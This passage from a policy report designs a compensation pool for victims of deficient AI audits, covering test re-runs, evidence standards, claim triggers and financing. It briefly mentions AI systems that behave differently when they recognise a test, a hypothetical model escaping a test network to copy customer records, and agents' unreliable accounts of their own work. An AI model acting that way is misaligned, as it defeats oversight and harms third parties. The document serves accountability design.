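A carbon buffer can replace a lost credit with an identical one without anyone having to value it, but a compensation fund for AI audits must estimate the cost of a missed stroke, a stolen database or a lost job. The implant cases are more like AI audits, but the French courts could compare purchase records with the number of implants sold. AI developers have no equally simple count that would reveal a bad audit.

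*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes research that raises the possibility that a system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Repeating the test may not expose such a system.

### Re-running a test on the audited version

A developer may release five new versions before a claim arrives, and testing the current one would not show whether the auditor missed the flaw. The pool could therefore require the developer to store the version the auditor examined.

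Suppose an auditor reports that a chatbot's safeguards fail on 2% of harmful requests. Eight months later, someone uses the chatbot to obtain dangerous instructions, and the victim claims that the audit was deficient. The panel re-runs the test on the stored version, using 1,000 requests. If the true failure rate is 2%, the panel will usually see between 11 and 29 failures by chance. It would therefore learn little from 26 failures, but 60 would be strong evidence that something was wrong with the original test.

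If the stored version passes and the harmful behaviour appears only in a later version, the audit was probably not to blame. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit state the conditions under which it remains valid, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse automatically after an important change. The pool could adopt that rule and refuse claims about later versions, unless the tested version already had the same flaw.

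Repeating a test fairly requires more than the model file. The Singapore Consensus recommends that evaluation reports also record the test environment, the task, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities and the rules for success. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the whole test environment and avoiding live websites, which can change. Even with a frozen environment, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns, some agent tests involve chance and no one can reproduce them exactly. The panel should therefore repeat such a test many times and compare the range of results.

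A stored model is also a target for thieves. The developer could keep the copy encrypted and give the auditor a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. If anyone changed the file, the fingerprint would no longer match.

A developer who feared a lawsuit might delete the copy of the model. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company withholds information without good reason. The pool has to apply this idea carefully, because assuming the deleted model was flawed would also count against the auditor. It would be fairer for the pool to pay the victim and recover the money from the developer.

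Re-running a test cannot show whether the auditor did all the work it promised. In the earlier stroke example, the auditor tested scans from two hospitals instead of ten. Repeating the test with scans from the same two hospitals would produce the same reassuring result. The panel would need the auditor's working papers to discover that it had skipped the other eight.

Those papers may be unreliable too. Ghanem and Al-Bander rank evidence by who could have altered it. The weakest is an AI agent's own account of what it did, followed by logs that its provider could change. Records with digital signatures and an outside witness are stronger, and the strongest records come from protected hardware, which also makes them hard for the provider to fabricate.

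A record can be genuine and secure but still incomplete, in which case it proves only what happened in the part of the test it covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an organisation that checked 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of each page. The pool should require auditors to state whether each test finished and what they left out.

### When the science is weak

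Caban (2026) argues in *Measurement Without Validity* that errors multiply as a test moves from its tasks to its simulated users to its scoring. If these stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of what the test was meant to measure, the final result keeps at most 42%. Caban presents this as a rough, unproved model. The pool could not use it to calculate damages, but it shows why several small weaknesses can make a test unreliable.

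The pool's standard can turn some of these weaknesses into duties that a claimant can check. Caban surveyed 55 papers on testing AI agents and found that 26 did not report how often graders agreed after allowing for chance. He proposes a minimum agreement score of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement, for results that decide whether a system can be released. If the standard required that minimum, an audit would clearly be deficient if the auditor never calculated the score.

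Kohli's results show that graders can agree and still be wrong, so the standard should also require auditors to compare a sample of the answers with human judgments. Auditors could meet that standard and still rely on a bad test, so the pool must decide whether to pay when every competent auditor trusted a test that later proved worthless. If it refuses, its average claims fall from $10 million to $5 million a year, but 15 victims of a shared flaw receive nothing. If it pays, it needs the larger reserve. Under the draft below, the pool pays the victims, because they had even less chance than the auditors of spotting the flaw.

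### A draft trigger

The panel would pay a claim if it found all of the following more likely than not:

1. A member of the pool audited the system, and the report was still in force when the harm occurred.
2. The auditor skipped required work, misreported its results or used a test that it should have known was invalid. Alternatively, an independent standards body has since withdrawn the test as invalid.
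3. The harmful flaw existed in the version that the auditor examined.
4. Proper work, or a valid test, would have had at least a 30% chance of exposing the flaw.
5. The flaw caused the claimant an injury, property damage or a financial loss of at least $10,000.

The claimant would not have to prove that the auditor owed it a duty or that it had read the report. This would remove the obstacle that defeated the lender in *Ultramares* and the investor in *Caparo*.

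The fourth condition is easier to meet than the usual court test. If proper work had only a 42% chance of preventing the harm, as in an earlier example, a court might award nothing, but the pool could pay 42% of the loss, or $2.1 million of a $5 million claim. Total payments would then roughly match the harm that deficient audits caused. The example's levy assumes full payment, so paying partial claims would leave a margin.

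Harm from the test itself needs a separate rule, because it can happen even when the audit report is accurate. If a model escapes from a test network and copies a shop's customer records, the shop should have to prove only that the test caused its loss. After paying the shop, the pool could decide whether the auditor, the developer or both must reimburse it.

### From claim to payment

A claimant would have three years from discovering the loss to apply, with no application fee. The claim would then go through these steps:

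1. Within 30 days, the auditor and developer hand over the audit records and give the panel secure access to the stored model.
2. By day 60, the panel decides whether the claim looks sound. If it does, an injured person can receive up to $100,000 at once for urgent costs.
3. Independent specialists re-run the important tests and check the auditor's working papers.
4. By day 180, the panel publishes its decision and reasons, leaving out details that could help an attacker. Either side can appeal.
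5. The pool pays the claimant and takes over the claimant's rights against anyone responsible.

No one on the panel should work for an auditor in the pool, since every auditor in the pool saves money when the panel rejects a claim. The pool should also pay panelists the same amount whatever they decide.

The pool pays the victim first, so the victim avoids a long wait while the auditor, its insurer and the developer blame one another. Suppose the panel awards $5 million because an auditor skipped a required check. The pool pays the award, then collects $100,000 from escrow, a $400,000 penalty from the auditor and perhaps $1 million from the auditor's professional indemnity insurer. The other members cover the remaining $3.5 million. If the developer had instead deceived a careful auditor, the pool would try to recover the full amount from the developer and would not penalize the auditor.

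A developer should not be able to claim for its own losses until the pool has paid everyone else. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. A pool that paid developers alongside injured patients would have that flaw. If money ran short in a given year, the pool would pay people with physical injuries first, then other outsiders, then developers and other clients of the auditor.

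### Paying for 15 claims at once

The pool could divide the $75 million cost of the shared flaw into layers:

| Order of payment | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First | $25 million | The pool's reserve |
| Second | $30 million | Reinsurance |
| Third | $20 million | An emergency charge of $1 million per member |

The emergency charge equals 20% of an average member's yearly fees, and some auditors might fail to pay it. Without the reinsurance, the pool would have $45 million and could pay 60 cents for each dollar of loss.

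Reinsurers would still have little data for pricing the second layer. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, which would help. CSIS also wants Congress to prepare government cover for catastrophic AI losses that hit many policyholders at once. A $75 million loss is probably too small for that cover, but a shared flaw that caused 1,500 claims would cost $7.5 billion, far more than 20 auditors could fund.

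These protections make the pool more expensive than the break-even figure suggests. If a shared flaw has a 1 in 15 chance of occurring each year, the reinsurer can expect to pay $2 million a year and might charge $4 million. In the first five years, the members' costs would be:

- $10 million for average claims;
- $2 million for the reinsurer's charge above its expected payments;
- $5 million to build the reserve;
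- $2 million for reviews and claims handling.

The total is $19 million a year, or 19% of fees. It falls to 14% once the reserve is full and stays there unless the pool has to rebuild the reserve. Auditors would probably pass most of this on to developers, adding about $95,000 to a $500,000 audit at first and $70,000 later. Penalties and money recovered from insurers or dishonest developers would reduce the cost, but if members stopped running the $30,000 check, average claims would rise by $10 million a year.
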